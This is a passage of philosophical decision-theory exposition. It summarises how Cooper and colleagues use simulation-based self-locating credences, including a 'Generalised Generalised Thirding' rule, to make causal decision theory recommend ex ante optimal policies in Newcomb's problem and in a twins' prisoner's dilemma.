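So far, only the agent's own acts have depended on her policy. In *Newcomb's problem*, a predictor's act does too. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, since her choice can't change what is already inside. If the predictor is reliable, the ex ante optimal policy is to take only the closed box.

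Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT could recommend the ex ante optimal policy in such cases if the agent had different beliefs about where she is. Suppose the predictor works by running a simulation of her, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation. Taking only the closed box causes the predictor to add $1 million if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is not. If she has credence 1/2 in each possibility, the expected value of taking only the closed box is therefore $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

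In another example, a predictor is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, runs a simulation only on Tails, and fills the closed box at random on Heads. The Heads world contains one history and the Tails world contains two, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder has credence 1/3 that she is in the simulation, and a halfer has 1/4.

With $1,000 in the open box, the thirder and the halfer both take only the closed box. Suppose the open box contains $400,000 instead. Taking only the closed box is then worth $750,000 ex ante, and taking both is worth $650,000. The thirder correctly takes only the closed box, because 1/3 of $1 million is more than 2/3 of $400,000. The halfer takes both boxes, because 1/4 of $1 million is less than 3/4 of $400,000.

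The same method can handle more complicated dependence. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each must either cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea's payoff is as follows.

| | Theodora stays silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
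|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The twins think alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. This model has six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so if Dorothea is a thirder, she has credence 6/7 that she is a simulation.

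With these credences, three policies are stable under CDT. Dorothea can always defect, which is worth about 2.08 ex ante, cooperate with probability 0.36, which is worth 1.68, or cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth 2.19. The last is the best policy available and the second is the worst. As before, the best policy is stable but is not the only stable one.

A simulation model of this kind exists only if the dependence can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a more general rule, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*. It requires only that the dependence be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional effect on everything that depends on it.

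Under this rule, the agent gives some credence to being each thing that depends on her. That credence is proportional to the expected number of times the thing acts, multiplied by a weight for how strongly it responds to her policy. She also considers that her choice may have a different effect if she is that thing. For example, if she is Theodora, choosing to cooperate may only make cooperation more likely. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy is then stable under CDT exactly when no small change to it would raise the ex ante value at a positive rate. The policy with the highest ex ante value is therefore always stable.

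This answers their question for a wide range of cases, but the credences no longer seem to describe where the agent is. Theodora's situation needn't look like Dorothea's, so Dorothea may have to give credence to histories at which she would make a different observation. Cooper and colleagues accept this, and give the example of twins who think alike but wear different-colored shoes. If one twin uses her shoes to rule out being the other, she may be unable to justify the best policy under CDT.

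The rule also doesn't determine a single set of credences. In another version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and the probability that Theodora stays silent on both occasions equals the overall probability that the drugged Dorothea cooperates. The best policy is to always try to cooperate. One permitted choice of weights gives Dorothea credence 1/6 that she is herself, and another gives her 1/3. Both make the best policy stable, so preferring ex ante optimal policies doesn't settle which credence she should have.

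No reasonable set of credences will work in every case if the dependence can be discontinuous. For instance, a predictor might respond only to whether an agent's probability of cooperating is exactly 1. Cooper and colleagues require that an agent give some credence to being any exact copy of her that might exist, give no credence to situations that can't occur under her policy, and expect her choice of an act to make any such copy more likely to choose it. They prove that some decision problem has a single best policy that no credences meeting these requirements can make stable under CDT.
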